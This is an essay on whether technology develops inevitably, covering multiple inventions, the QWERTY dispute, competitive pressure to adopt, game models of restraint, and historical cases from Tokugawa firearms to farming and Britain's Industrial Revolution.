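The transistor is a peacetime example. Two German physicists invented one at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris two months after Bell Labs did. Kelly writes in an earlier essay, *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), that France chose to spend its research money on nuclear power rather than on modernising its telephones, so Westinghouse saw no home market and closed the laboratory. The United States modernised its telephone system and invested heavily in semiconductors. Transistors still came into use, but the French decision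 affected which country built an industry on them.

### Societies that never met

Societies that developed without contact are the closest thing we have to a rerun of history. Barnett and colleagues chose one striking pair, the Aztecs and the Spanish, and Drago replied that Mesoamerica had no carts. Kelly made a more systematic comparison, using the archaeologist John Troeng's list of 53 prehistoric innovations that people made independently in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. People in the Americas made 22 of them too. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93 for the first three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 is a perfect match. He concludes that technology takes essentially the same direction whenever it develops.

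Kelly's figures are decent evidence that simple techniques come before complicated ones, but they don't show that a society's next invention is fixed. The list includes only innovations made in at least three regions, so it can't show how often a region went without one. Nor did every region start from nothing. Kelly dates the crossing into the Americas to between 20,000 and 10,000 BC, and the settlers presumably brought their skills with them. A high correlation is also compatible with a lot of disorder. If two societies make the same twelve inventions, three in each of four eras, and go through the eras in the same order but make the inventions within each era in reverse order, the rank correlation is still 0.89.

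Some of his individual cases are more impressive. Hunters in the Amazon and in Borneo both padded their poisoned darts with fibre, held the blowgun with both hands close to the mouth, and moved the far end in small circles while they aimed. Any long pipe wobbles when someone holds it, so there may be few good ways to shoot with one.

Like other large states, the Inca Empire needed records, but it kept them differently. Its officials recorded dates, inventories and tax data on khipus, which are sets of knotted cords, according to Archaeology's *A Knotty Problem* (2025). The anthropology magazine SAPIENS reports that no civilisation in South America invented graphical writing in the 10,000 years after people first arrived. Researchers have yet to confirm that any khipu from before the Spanish conquest records a historical event. Using cords instead of writing may have affected what the Incas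 could pass on.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected surprising divergences in premodern technology. In *No True Scotland* (Maas, 2026), he argues against dismissing them by saying that only "real" technological civilisations count. If a civilisation must have monuments, roads and armies to count as real, the claim that all civilisations converge on them is circular. Judging civilisations by their surviving art favours people who built in stone. The Kushan built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall at Peshawar, but lightning burned them down. Judging by how well people lived would exclude oppressive empires, whose technologies were just as real. Judging by which societies lasted introduces survivorship bias.

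Maas takes more seriously the idea that premodern technologies matter only if they led towards the Industrial Revolution. But scholars disagree about whether its crucial ingredient was coal, a large population, printing or a culture of improvement, so they can't agree on which earlier technologies led to it.

Maas is right that the same standard must apply to evidence for and against convergence. Anyone who counts Aztec irrigation as evidence for it can't dismiss the stick charts that Marshall Islanders used for navigation. But a collection of surprising divergences has the same defect as a catalogue of multiple inventions, because nobody knows how many unsurprising cases there were. Maas also quotes a later essay in which Heilbroner argued that under capitalism an "economic force field" guides the use of new techniques, so their path is easier to explain than in ancient China or Rome. A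 determinist who limited the claim to capitalism could accept all of Maas's cases, but could no longer use the Aztecs as evidence.

### How many routes are there?

Arguments about the order in which technologies arrive often use a technology tree, a diagram that links each technology to the ones it requires. The strategy game *Civilization* did much to popularize the idea. According to Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, the game's designer, Sid Meier, put its tree together quickly after cursory research and meant to replace it with an accurate one, but it was so much fun that it stayed. A tree based on real history is also limited, because it can show which earlier technologies inventors used but not which ones they could have done without.

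Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, asks how different today's technology would be if history had taken another course soon after our species evolved. He argues that path dependence is strong, meaning that early events have a large and lasting effect on which technologies people end up with. One reason is that inventors often combine existing things, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. A hundred components make 4,950 different pairs, 161,700 sets of three and about 3.9 million sets of four. Inventors explore these combinations haphazardly and leave many untried. A few of the options they find get an early lead, often by accident, which then helps them succeed further.

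Wars have provided small tests of this question. After 1914, scientists on opposing sides had trouble getting each other's journals and stopped meeting at conferences, and the share of citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%. If the next discoveries had been fixed in advance, the two groups should have kept making similar ones. But a study that Clancy describes found that the titles of their papers became less alike each year until the war ended. Governments may also have wanted different work from them, so isolation need not explain all of this. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively.

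The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that the slightest early change would have sent evolution down a radically different path. Mokyr argues by analogy with Darwinian biology that technological history is more contingent than people usually suppose. Clancy doesn't go as far as Gould, for three reasons. Most possible combinations may be useless, leaving far fewer worth finding. Nature has only a few universal regularities, and people can probably discover them by many routes. Human inventors, unlike evolution, can also look ahead and skip many combinations that won't work.

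He concludes that people can probably have a big effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, but he suspects that the major ones will tend to show up eventually. This judgement is hard to test, because no delay could count against "eventually". It still leaves considerable room for policies that redirect research.

### The keyboard dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of a lasting early lead. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that its designers arranged the letters partly to stop early typewriters from jamming. Typists then learned that layout and employers bought machines to suit them, and this continued after better machines had solved the jamming problem. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

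A worse design can win if people benefit from using what others use. Suppose the QWERTY keyboard is worth 10 to each typist, plus 1 for every thousand people already using it, because more jobs and teachers use a common layout. A rival is worth 12, plus the same bonus for its own users. If both start together, typists choose the rival. But if QWERTY already has 3,000 users when the rival appears, the next typist compares 13 with 12 and chooses QWERTY, which adds to its lead. No typist then gains by switching alone, even though all of them would be better off if they switched together.

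Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). In the example's terms, they doubted that the rival was worth 12. They pointed out that Dvorak had been the Navy's expert on such studies during the war, and they found serious faults in the Navy's comparison. In a government test in 1956, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than QWERTY typists who got extra practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also asked why large employers hadn't retrained their typists if doing so paid for itself in ten days, since a company that owned its machines and trained its typists could switch without waiting for anyone else.

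David later defended the wider idea in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*. He calls a process path dependent if it cannot escape the effects of its own history, whether or not the result is inefficient. QWERTY may still fit that definition. The critics have the stronger argument about typing speed, but if several layouts work about equally well, an accident could have decided between them with little loss to typists. The typewriter itself would probably have arrived anyway, since several inventors in England and America came up with one at about the same time.

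The point about large employers also doesn't apply to every technology. It holds for keyboards because the person who reads a letter doesn't need the same keyboard as the person who typed it. A railway company that prefers a different track width can't switch so easily on its own, because its trains have to run on its neighbours' lines.

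## Does competition force everyone to adopt?

A country that fails to match its rivals' technology can lose markets or land to a richer or better-armed rival. Dafoe calls this mechanism military-economic adaptationism and uses it to explain long-run patterns in history.

### Copy or lose

The mechanism starts with differences between societies, which vary for all sorts of reasons in their tools, laws and ways of organising work. Some of these differences make a society richer or stronger in war, and it gains people, trade and territory, often at its rivals' expense. The rivals can copy what works or keep losing ground until someone conquers or absorbs them. Either way the useful technology spreads, and after enough rounds nearly every surviving society has it.

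This outcome can occur even if nobody wants it. A ruler who dislikes factories may still build them for fear of a neighbour who has them. So the argument applies even to people who would give up wealth, but not their independence, to keep their way of life.

How long a society can refuse a new technology depends on how large an advantage it gives those who adopt it. Suppose two countries start out equally rich. One adopts a technique that lets it grow at 2% a year, and the other refuses it and grows at 1%. After ten years the adopter is about 10% richer, a gap that a determined government in the other country could probably accept. After a century the adopter is about 2.7 times as rich. If the technology is instead a weapon that wins a war in a month, a country that refuses it could be defeated before it has time to reconsider.

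Dafoe allows that competition is not always intense. He treats his mechanism as a special case of a broader theory, in which something selects among the many ways that a society and its technology could develop. When competition is intense, only a few paths are viable and the determinists are right, but otherwise tastes, beliefs and interests can determine the path, as they did with the bicycle. We therefore need evidence on how intense competition is, and for which technologies.

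### Two centuries of adoption

Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested whether countries take up new technology faster when power is more evenly divided among states. They argue that industries that a new technology would ruin lobby their government against it, often successfully, and cite an earlier estimate that such lobbying accounts for about half of the variation in how technologies spread. In their account, a threat from abroad encourages adoption because a technologically backward country is more likely to lose a dispute, and the lobbying industries would suffer from the defeat too.

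In the model, the threat is greater when rivals are close in strength. If one side is much weaker, it backs down, and a little more technology would not have helped it. Both sides stand firm only when the gap between them is smaller than some amount Δ, and then a little extra strength may decide the result. If rivals' strengths are evenly distributed between −γ and γ, the chance that a country near the middle has its next quarrel with a rival that close is about Δ/γ. With Δ at 1 and γ at 4, the chance is 25%. If the rivals bunch together so that γ falls to 2, the chance rises to 50%, and the government has more reason to overrule the lobbyists.

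Milner and Solstad followed 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. This gave them some 82,500 observations, each recording how fast the use of one technology per head grew in one country in one year. For each year they also measured how concentrated power was, using the formula

C = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)],

where *n* is the number of states and πᵢ is state *i*'s average share of the world's people, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, and energy use. C is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. In a world of four states, C would be 0.2 if one had 40% of the total and the others 20% each, and 0.4 if one had 55% and the others 15% each. The real figure stayed between 0.22 and 0.42.

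They found that when C was one standard deviation (0.04) below its average, the use of a typical technology grew by 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. At the higher rate, use per head doubles in a little over 12 years rather than 16. This effect is larger than those they found for civil war, war between states or a change of political regime. The effect was about 20% larger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat, as one would expect if fear of rivals were the cause. Past changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration.

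The 82,500 observations are less informative than they sound, because concentration has only one value per year. Milner and Solstad therefore repeated the test on 188 yearly world averages, where concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in the pace of adoption. But those years are a single history, in which many other things rose and fell together. Iron, steel and energy use are also partly measures of technology, although the result held when Milner and Solstad removed them from the index.

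A more basic limit is that the study measures how fast countries adopt technologies, not whether they can refuse them. It includes its 20 technologies partly because many countries came to use them widely, so it could not have included one that most countries rejected. The results are good evidence that competition can bring adoption forward by years, but no evidence that it makes refusal impossible.

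Sweden's first railways show both the pressure to adopt and the room for choice. For more than a quarter of a century, parliament debated and rejected state funding, while private schemes failed to raise the money. Opponents' warnings included the claim that railways would spread cholera. In October 1853 the Crimean War broke out between Russia and the Ottoman Empire. The Swedish parliament met weeks later, and supporters of state railways soon won the argument. One of them compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15% of government revenue on building railways.

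Railways cut Swedish freight rates by more than half, yet the prospect of such gains had not been enough to get them built. Fear of war changed when they were built and helped put the state in charge of the main lines. But the war itself seems to have alarmed the politicians, rather than the gradual shift that the index measures. Between 1845 and 1853 concentration fell by only a third of a standard deviation, which by Milner and Solstad's estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year.

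### When both sides would rather abstain

Competition can also lead countries to adopt something they would all prefer to do without. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to adopt a dangerous technology. Their payoffs are symmetric, and the first country's are as follows.

| | Rival abstains | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Adopt** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival abstains, adopting gives 4 instead of 3. If the rival adopts, adopting gives 2 instead of 0. Adopting is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both adopt and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both abstained. Trust doesn't help here, just as it didn't between two companies when racing alone gave the best result.

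A penalty can change this. If an adopter faces a sanction *s* with probability *p*, adopting alone is worth 4 − *ps* on average. Abstaining together is worth 3, so neither country gains by breaking an agreement to abstain if *ps* exceeds 1. A sanction of 5 is too weak if the chance of detecting and punishing the adopter is 10%, but strong enough if the chance is 30%.

The agreement is still fragile if *ps* is only slightly above 1. If the rival has already adopted, adopting gives 2 − *ps* and abstaining gives 0, so a country does better by adopting as long as *ps* is below 2. Between 1 and 2, there are two stable outcomes, one where both countries abstain and one where both adopt, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Above 2, abstaining is better whatever the rival does.

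Countries often have no higher authority to punish them, but each can threaten to adopt if the other does. Suppose they collect these payoffs every year and value each year's payoff at 90% of the year before. A country that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival finds out and follows, and 2 a year after that. Cheating then leaves it better off only if the rival takes seven years or more to respond. The threat deters cheating because the rival can still catch up. If a lead of a few years brought permanent dominance, the threat would fail because the rival could no longer punish the cheat.

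Agreements also become harder to keep as more parties join, because it becomes more likely that at least one will break them. Hanson's "someone somewhere" claim rests on the same reasoning. If each party independently has a 95% chance of holding back, three parties will all do so 86% of the time (0.95³), but 20 parties will do so only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). For 20 parties to be as reliable as three, each would need a 99.2% chance of holding back. With the payoffs above, a single breach also gives each of the others a reason to follow, so all 20 may end up adopting.

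### Five technologies that people tried to refuse or control

For real cases, the game suggests looking at how much a lone adopter would gain, whether something else would do the same job, and how many parties would have to hold back.

| Technology | Advantage | Substitutes | Capable actors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Large in war, small in peacetime | Swords, spears and bows | Many domains under one dominant government | Tight limits on manufacture, but villagers and warriors kept their guns |
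| Nuclear weapons | Very large in war | Partial: conventional forces or an ally's protection | A few dozen states | Most programmes ended, but some states built arsenals |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity | Many industrial countries | Heavy regulation in the United States, wide use elsewhere |
| Human cloning | Slow to arrive | Ordinary reproduction | Uncertain, probably many countries | No country has adopted it so far |
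| Strong encryption in the 1990s | Immediate | Weaker encryption, or a version the government could open | Anyone who could write or copy software | American controls collapsed within five years |

Japan is the most famous case and the most misleading. In 1543 Portuguese traders showed two matchlock muskets to the lord of the island of Tanegashima. He bought both and ordered a local sword maker to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's land and tourism ministry. Guns then played an important part in the civil wars that ended with the founding of the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603 to 1868.

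In 1979 Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese had once stopped using guns for more than 200 years. His book became the standard proof that a society can give up a superior weapon. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians have rejected the book's argument as unsupported by the archives. They found that a 1588 order to disarm villagers, often cited as the start of gun control in Japan, was mainly meant to stop villagers from carrying swords, the mark of the warrior class. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to kill animals that damaged their crops.

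The surviving counts are hard to reconcile with the idea that Japan had given up guns. In major parts of the Kumamoto domain, the territory of a single lord, villagers owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In 1745, 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns, nearly one for every two households. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200.

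A weaker version of Perrin's claim may still hold. A 2021 blog post by lupusyonderboy, *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes Alexander Astroth's argument that gun manufacture and improvement ceased in the seventeenth century because the shogunate deliberately ended them, not because peace had made guns irrelevant. "Ceased" is too strong. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* describes gunsmiths in the town of Kunitomo who made barrels lighter and added screws to their locks over the years. It also reports that the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftspeople to Kunitomo to learn the trade, then set up a hidden gun works that was still producing weapons in the nineteenth century. But the restrictions were real, and matchlocks remained the dominant type for more than three centuries.

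So the shogunate probably slowed the production and improvement of guns, but it did not eliminate them. This fits Dafoe's mechanism well. Warring lords copied the musket at once, and restrictions took hold only after one government had beaten its rivals and closely limited foreign trade. Even then, a lord who thought he might need guns one day had a reason to cheat, and at least one did for generations.

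Nuclear weapons are harder to explain by this mechanism. They give an enormous military advantage and states have never stopped competing, yet most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that Maas counts in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) ended without a bomb. Some states gave up little, since the count includes programmes that governments only considered. Others could rely on a powerful ally's weapons as a partial substitute. Milner and Solstad also cite studies showing that the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their rivalry, cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. They suggest that such cooperation is easier when a few states hold most of the power.

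The two superpowers kept their nuclear weapons, and nine states have them today. Restraint failed to prevent nuclear weapons from existing, but it has limited them to far fewer states than the simple game predicts.

Barnett and colleagues' account of nuclear power, human cloning and encryption suits their company's aim of automating all work, but much of it is plausible. They overstate their case when they write that Americans nearly ended nuclear power, since reactors still supply almost a fifth of the country's electricity. But the cheap substitutes they point to do help explain why nuclear power is so heavily regulated. A substitute can let a country refuse a technology without falling far behind its rivals, even if its citizens end up worse off. A country that burns coal instead of using nuclear power, for example, may have dirtier air and more deaths from it.

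They set human cloning aside because its benefits would arrive slowly, and they add that it has been feasible for only about one generation. A state that raised a cohort of cloned children today would wait at least 20 years for them to start work. A state that bans cloning gives up very little this decade, so that these bans have lasted so far is only weak evidence about whether bans would last on technologies with immediate benefits.

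Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, which was immediately useful to anyone sending money or secrets over the internet. The United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that encrypted messages but would have let the government read them. Encryption software spread around the world anyway. Copying it cost almost nothing, so a huge number of people would have had to hold back to stop it from spreading.

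But encryption, like Britain's ban on exporting machinery, is a poor test of whether a society can forgo a technology, because neither government was trying to give the technology up. The American government wanted to keep strong encryption for itself and hold a key to everyone else's.

### The technologies nobody built

Five cases are too few to say how often restraint succeeds. In a much wider survey in Verfassungsblog, Maas concludes that the record is better than one would expect if states simply followed their rational interests, and often better than people expected at the time.

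His list mixes several kinds of event. Some of the delays weren't restraint, because nobody decided anything. Weavers worked for about five thousand years without the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, apparently because no one thought of it until 1733. Other delays came from earlier choices about where to put money and attention. Research on neural networks, the approach behind most AI today, may have lost decades because funding and computer hardware favoured a rival approach.

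For centuries, investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills because they widely but wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. This fits the game, in which people respond to the sanctions they expect, whether or not a law backs them.

Maas also lists technologies that governments considered and dropped. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network.

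Several of Maas's entries need more support than a short survey can give. He counts Tokugawa Japan as a 250-year ban on firearms, but the evidence in Enomoto contradicts this. Electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, and he attributes their decline to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Taste may have mattered, but the batteries of the time stored so little energy that this alone would have put off anyone planning a long trip.

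Maas finds that governments also stopped for different reasons. Sometimes a project looked too expensive or unlikely to work, and sometimes the cause was infighting, political instability or diplomatic bargaining. Restraint seemed to reflect real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases, and only those clearly count as steering. A weapons project abandoned because two ministries quarrelled is an example of contingency.

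He warns that the list is probably too short. People remember the weapons that states built and the arms agreements that failed, but a cancelled project leaves only a few papers in an archive. When historians do find one, they may assume it would have failed anyway. These gaps could make refusals look much rarer than they were. Suppose engineers could have built 100 useful technologies, but built 80 and abandoned 20, and historians know about only five of the abandoned ones. The record would show five refusals in 85 cases, or about 6%, when the true figure was 20%.

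Counting abandoned projects can also overstate how often governments give up workable technologies. If 15 of the 20 abandoned projects would have failed for technical reasons, they were never real alternatives, and the true rate is five in 85. To tell these situations apart, someone would have to judge whether each cancelled project would have worked, without treating the fact that nobody built it as evidence. Until then, Maas's survey establishes that governments do abandon technologies that many people expected, but not how often.

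### What would refute the substitutes argument?

Barnett and colleagues can answer lists like this one with their two exceptions, for technologies with good substitutes and for those that are slow to pay off.

Both exceptions follow from the game. A country's temptation to break an agreement is the difference between adopting alone and abstaining together, which was 4 − 3 = 1. A good substitute reduces this difference. If the country could get most of the benefit another way, adopting alone might be worth only 3.2, and a *ps* of 0.2 would be enough to deter it. Delay also reduces the temptation, because a gain of 1 that arrives after 30 years is worth only about 0.21 today if the country discounts the future by 5% a year.

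But the reply leaves out another term in the game, the expected penalty *ps*. A large gain rules out restraint only if nobody can make *ps* larger than the gain. Barnett and colleagues assume that nobody can for the most valuable technologies. That may be true, but it depends on how visible the technology is, who supplies its ingredients and how much other states are willing to sacrifice to stop it, and the size of the advantage doesn't settle any of these.

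To refute them, a case would need to show capable parties giving up, for a long time, a technology that people knew how to build, that offered a large and fast advantage, and that had no close substitute. Teller's giant bomb does not qualify, because ordinary hydrogen bombs could already destroy any city. Radiological weapons do not qualify for much the same reason, since all three countries that abandoned them had or soon got nuclear weapons.

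Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes come closest to a counterexample, but only to the claim that competition forces every country to adopt a technology. That claim is false, since dozens of states have lived for decades beside nuclear-armed rivals or neighbours without building a bomb, and most of them have kept their independence. These cases don't refute the claim that somebody will build the technology, because somebody did. Barnett and colleagues' argument depends on this second claim, which leaves open how many countries follow and on what terms.

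The second claim is also very hard to test, because a test would require a technology that nobody built, and we can't be sure how great an advantage it would have given. Drago's charge that the position is unfalsifiable is therefore strongest here. Technologies that people did build present the reverse problem, because their advantages seem obvious once armies and companies depend on them.

The test would be fairer if someone fixed the thresholds in advance. For example, an advantage could count as overwhelming if experts at the time expected it to double a country's output or decide a major war within ten years, and a substitute could count as close if it cost at most 50% more. People who did not know the outcomes could then score a long list of proposed technologies, using documents written before anyone decided whether to build them. If developers went ahead with nearly every technology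 above the thresholds and dropped many of those below, that would be good evidence for Barnett and colleagues' rule. If a fair number above the thresholds remained unbuilt, the rule would be wrong. Without such a test, the rule is a reasonable guess that fits a handful of cases they chose themselves.

### Where restraint has held

In the cases so far, restraint has been easiest where a country gained little by going ahead while others held back, or where the gains took decades to arrive. The Mechanize argument is right on this point, which applies to cloning, much of nuclear power and several of the weapons on Maas's list.

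Where the gain from adopting a technology was large, restraint has needed someone who could detect violations and punish them. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and big industrial plants, which other governments have some chance of finding, and the most powerful states had their own reasons to keep newcomers out. They could protect states that abstained as well as threaten those that didn't, and the offer of protection meant that a smaller penalty was enough. Encryption software, by contrast, could cross a border on a disk or over a telephone line, and no government could have found every copy. Even the shogunate, which had more authority over its lords than any state has over its rivals, failed to detect a gun works in Sendai.

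This kind of restraint also tends to be unequal. The states that enforced it on others kept the technology themselves, and states that abstained had to trust them not to abuse the advantage. Milner and Solstad's results also suggest that evenly matched rivals adopt faster. If so, restraint is easiest when a few states dominate the rest.

Maas also finds, in Verfassungsblog, that countries have more often held back on their own when a project had a long and uncertain path to completion with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when the public disliked it, or when a single institution controlled it. A technology that earns money at each stage gives its developers both a reason and the means to take the next step. He thinks these three conditions are missing or weaker for AI. A single institution can also stop only the projects under its authority. The committee that cancelled OGAS, a Soviet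 computer network, had no say over the American one.

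## Did anyone choose farming or industrialisation, and could either have been stopped?

In the several thousand years after the last ice age, people took up farming in the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes, and later in sub-Saharan Africa and eastern North America. Most of these groups could not have heard of one another, so people must have invented farming independently on several continents. That is much harder to explain as coincidence than two men patenting the telephone.

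In a 2001 paper, Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger, who study cultural evolution, argued that agriculture was impossible during the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, but mandatory during the Holocene, the warmer epoch since. During the last ice age, the air held too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well, and the climate swung too sharply for anyone to depend on a harvest. Once the climate settled, groups that got more food from each acre outnumbered their neighbours and pushed them aside. This is Dafoe's mechanism working over millennia. It doesn't require any particular group to farm by a certain date, and people in eastern North America started at least five thousand years after those in the Middle East.

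### More food and shorter people

It is hard to explain why people took up farming, because their skeletons suggest that it didn't make life better. Studies that Mark Cohen and George Armelagos collected in 1984 found more signs of infection and poor nutrition after the change to farming in most of the regions they covered. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to that prediction, early farmers were about 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers before them. The DNA matters because Europe's first farmers descended largely from migrants, who might have been shorter for genetic reasons.

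Bones can be misleading evidence of health, because a person who dies quickly of an illness doesn't develop the scars that a survivor would. Some of the damage in farmers' bones may therefore come from illnesses that would have killed a forager. This is less of a problem for the evidence on height.

The usual explanation for why people kept farming is that there were soon too many of them to go back to foraging. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers, who start to farm and whose number then grows by 0.1% a year. After one generation there are about 103 people, who could return to foraging with a little hardship. After 700 years there are 200, and after 2,300 years there are 1,000, nine-tenths of whom would starve if everyone stopped farming. Each generation chose only whether to plant again next spring, not whether to farm or forage for ever, and the hardship that stopping would cause grew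 too slowly for anyone to notice.

On this account, farming easily fails the test for steering, because the farmers' early alternatives had gone by the time anyone could have known where planting would lead.

### People who went back

People became locked into farming much more slowly than this story usually implies. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James Scott points out that about four thousand years separate the first domesticated grain in the Middle East from the first states that depended on it. For most of that time people mixed planting with hunting, fishing, herding and gathering, and relied on whichever was doing well. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow make a similar case in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They cite experiments suggesting that determined growers could have domesticated wild wheat within 200 years, and perhaps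 within 30. In the Middle East it took about 3,000 years, so people there were presumably not desperate for grain.

Some people refused to farm, and others gave up growing most of their crops. Foragers in southern Scandinavia lived near farmers for more than a thousand years before farming took hold there. In Britain, the ancestors of the people who built Stonehenge largely stopped growing cereals around 3300 BC and went back to gathering hazelnuts, although they kept their cattle and pigs.

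Graeber and Wengrow take such cases as evidence of freedom, and they are right about the people concerned, since a community could decline to farm for longer than any modern country has existed. But the cases also fit the argument of Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, which requires only that farmers had a slight average advantage, repeated over thousands of years. Farming eventually replaced foraging in Scandinavia, and Britain went back to growing cereals in the Bronze Age. To prevent farming altogether, people in at least half a dozen separate regions would all have had to abstain, without knowing that the others existed.

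The gap Scott describes between early farming and the first states is more relevant to what form farming took. He argues that early states grew up around grain because it ripens above ground at a known time, so a tax collector can see it, measure it and take it away. If people could farm for four thousand years without tax collectors, then farming did not automatically bring kings and forced labour. People could still choose to farm without a state long after they had begun to lose the choice of whether to farm at all.

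### Why Britain?

Frey and Rahbari's *Automation and its enemies* cites an estimate that the world's income per head doubled every 6,000 years before 1750 and has doubled every 50 years since. Industrialisation caused much of that change, and unlike farming, it began in one place, Britain. Explanations of why it began there differ in how much they attribute to people's choices.

Robert Allen's explanation leaves the least room for choice. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Allen, an economic historian, argues that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to replace workers with machines in Britain when it wasn't profitable elsewhere. Suppose a spinning machine costs 600 pence a year to own and run, and saves 80 days of work. If a day's work costs 10 pence, the machine saves 800 pence and its owner gains 200. At 6 pence a day, it saves only 480 and the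 owner loses 120. This can explain why the French didn't adopt the machines without assuming they were prejudiced against them. If British engineers later reduce the machine's cost to 400 pence, it becomes profitable in both places and spreads.

Nobody chose where the coal was, but people did have some influence over wages. Allen attributes Britain's high wages largely to its success in trade, which it fought for with tariffs and warships. Those who voted for the warships, however, weren't trying to make spinning machines profitable. Allen's theory also has trouble explaining spinning machines, which should be its best example. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have found that hand spinners, most of them women and children, earned very little, so the owner of a spinning machine would have had much less to save on wages.

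Mokyr starts from knowledge instead. He distinguishes techniques, which are instructions for making or doing something, from their epistemic base, the understanding of nature they rest on. When that base is smallest, people know only that a technique works, usually because somebody stumbled on it, and they can't improve it much because they don't know why it works. A broad base lets them search for better techniques on purpose. Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, for instance, relied on the weight of the atmosphere, which experimenters had demonstrated only in the previous century.

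This gives Mokyr a reply to the lists of multiple inventions. If Edison had never lived, somebody else would have made the light bulb, but only because a whole community already understood electricity. Mokyr thinks that if the West had never discovered electricity, probably nobody would have made one. In that case, he thinks humanity would also never have had antibiotics or digital computers. He cannot test a claim about what would never have happened. Still, his point weakens any argument from Bell and Gray that inventions are inevitable, because both men had read the same science.

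Mokyr thinks that even once the knowledge exists, chance can affect whether someone turns it into a technique and whether an economy, with its own tastes and biases, adopts that technique. His account also includes the person who came closest to wanting industrialisation before it happened, Francis Bacon. In the early seventeenth century, Bacon argued that organised research into nature should improve human life, and the founders of the Royal Society in 1660 took him as their model. He was right about the general direction but did not foresee factories, so he can hardly be said to have steered towards them.

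A third school credits political institutions, above all the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which William of Orange replaced James II and Parliament gained firm control over taxation and law. On this account, a great deal depended on choice, and also on the weather that carried William's fleet safely to Devon. But the people who invited William were worried about a Catholic king and were not trying to promote industry. The Dutch also had representative government, high wages and excellent scientists, but did not industrialise first. They lacked cheap coal, which supports Allen's explanation.

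### The people who used to stop machines

Carl Frey, an economist at Oxford, puts more weight on rulers' decisions. In *The Technology Trap* (2019) he argues that rulers had long sided with workers against machines that would replace them, because unemployed craftsmen might revolt and rulers gained little from the machines. Frey and Rahbari report that many European cities banned automatic looms in the seventeenth century for fear of unrest. FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, a review from a progressive think tank, adds that the Austrian emperor Francis I was still blocking new factories in Vienna and banning imported technology at the start of the nineteenth century. Frey and Rahbari write that British governments were the first to side with the inventors, which might explain why Britain industrialised first.

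According to *Book review*, a summary of Frey's book on the forum GreaterWrong, most of the key inventions of the early Industrial Revolution would have been feasible a century or two sooner, but they were blocked by the political power of the guilds, associations of craftsmen that controlled who could practise a trade in a town, and how. If this is right, it counts against the claim by Barnett and colleagues that technologies appear soon after their prerequisites. The summary makes an exception for steam engines, which helps to reconcile Frey with Mokyr. Missing science can't explain the absence of spinning machines, because they needed only wood, metal and ingenuity, but an engine that worked by air pressure couldn't be built until people understood the physics.

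However, feasible machines may have gone unused for reasons other than guild opposition. Allen would say they were unprofitable. Showing that guilds were responsible requires cases in which somebody tried to use a machine and a guild or ruler prevented it, as happened with the loom bans. FEPS also relays a weaker argument from Frey, that opposition to technology helps explain why incomes in Spain hardly rose between the first and eighteenth centuries. But in a Malthusian economy, incomes would hardly have risen whatever machines the guilds allowed.

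The economists Desmet and Parente argue that guilds stopped blocking new machines because markets grew. In their account, a new machine isn't worth fighting over in a small market. In a larger market it is, and the guild succeeds in blocking it. In a still larger one, the profits from adopting the machine are big enough for its backers to overcome the guild. The general consensus, as they describe it, is instead that guilds declined once people realised the harm they did.

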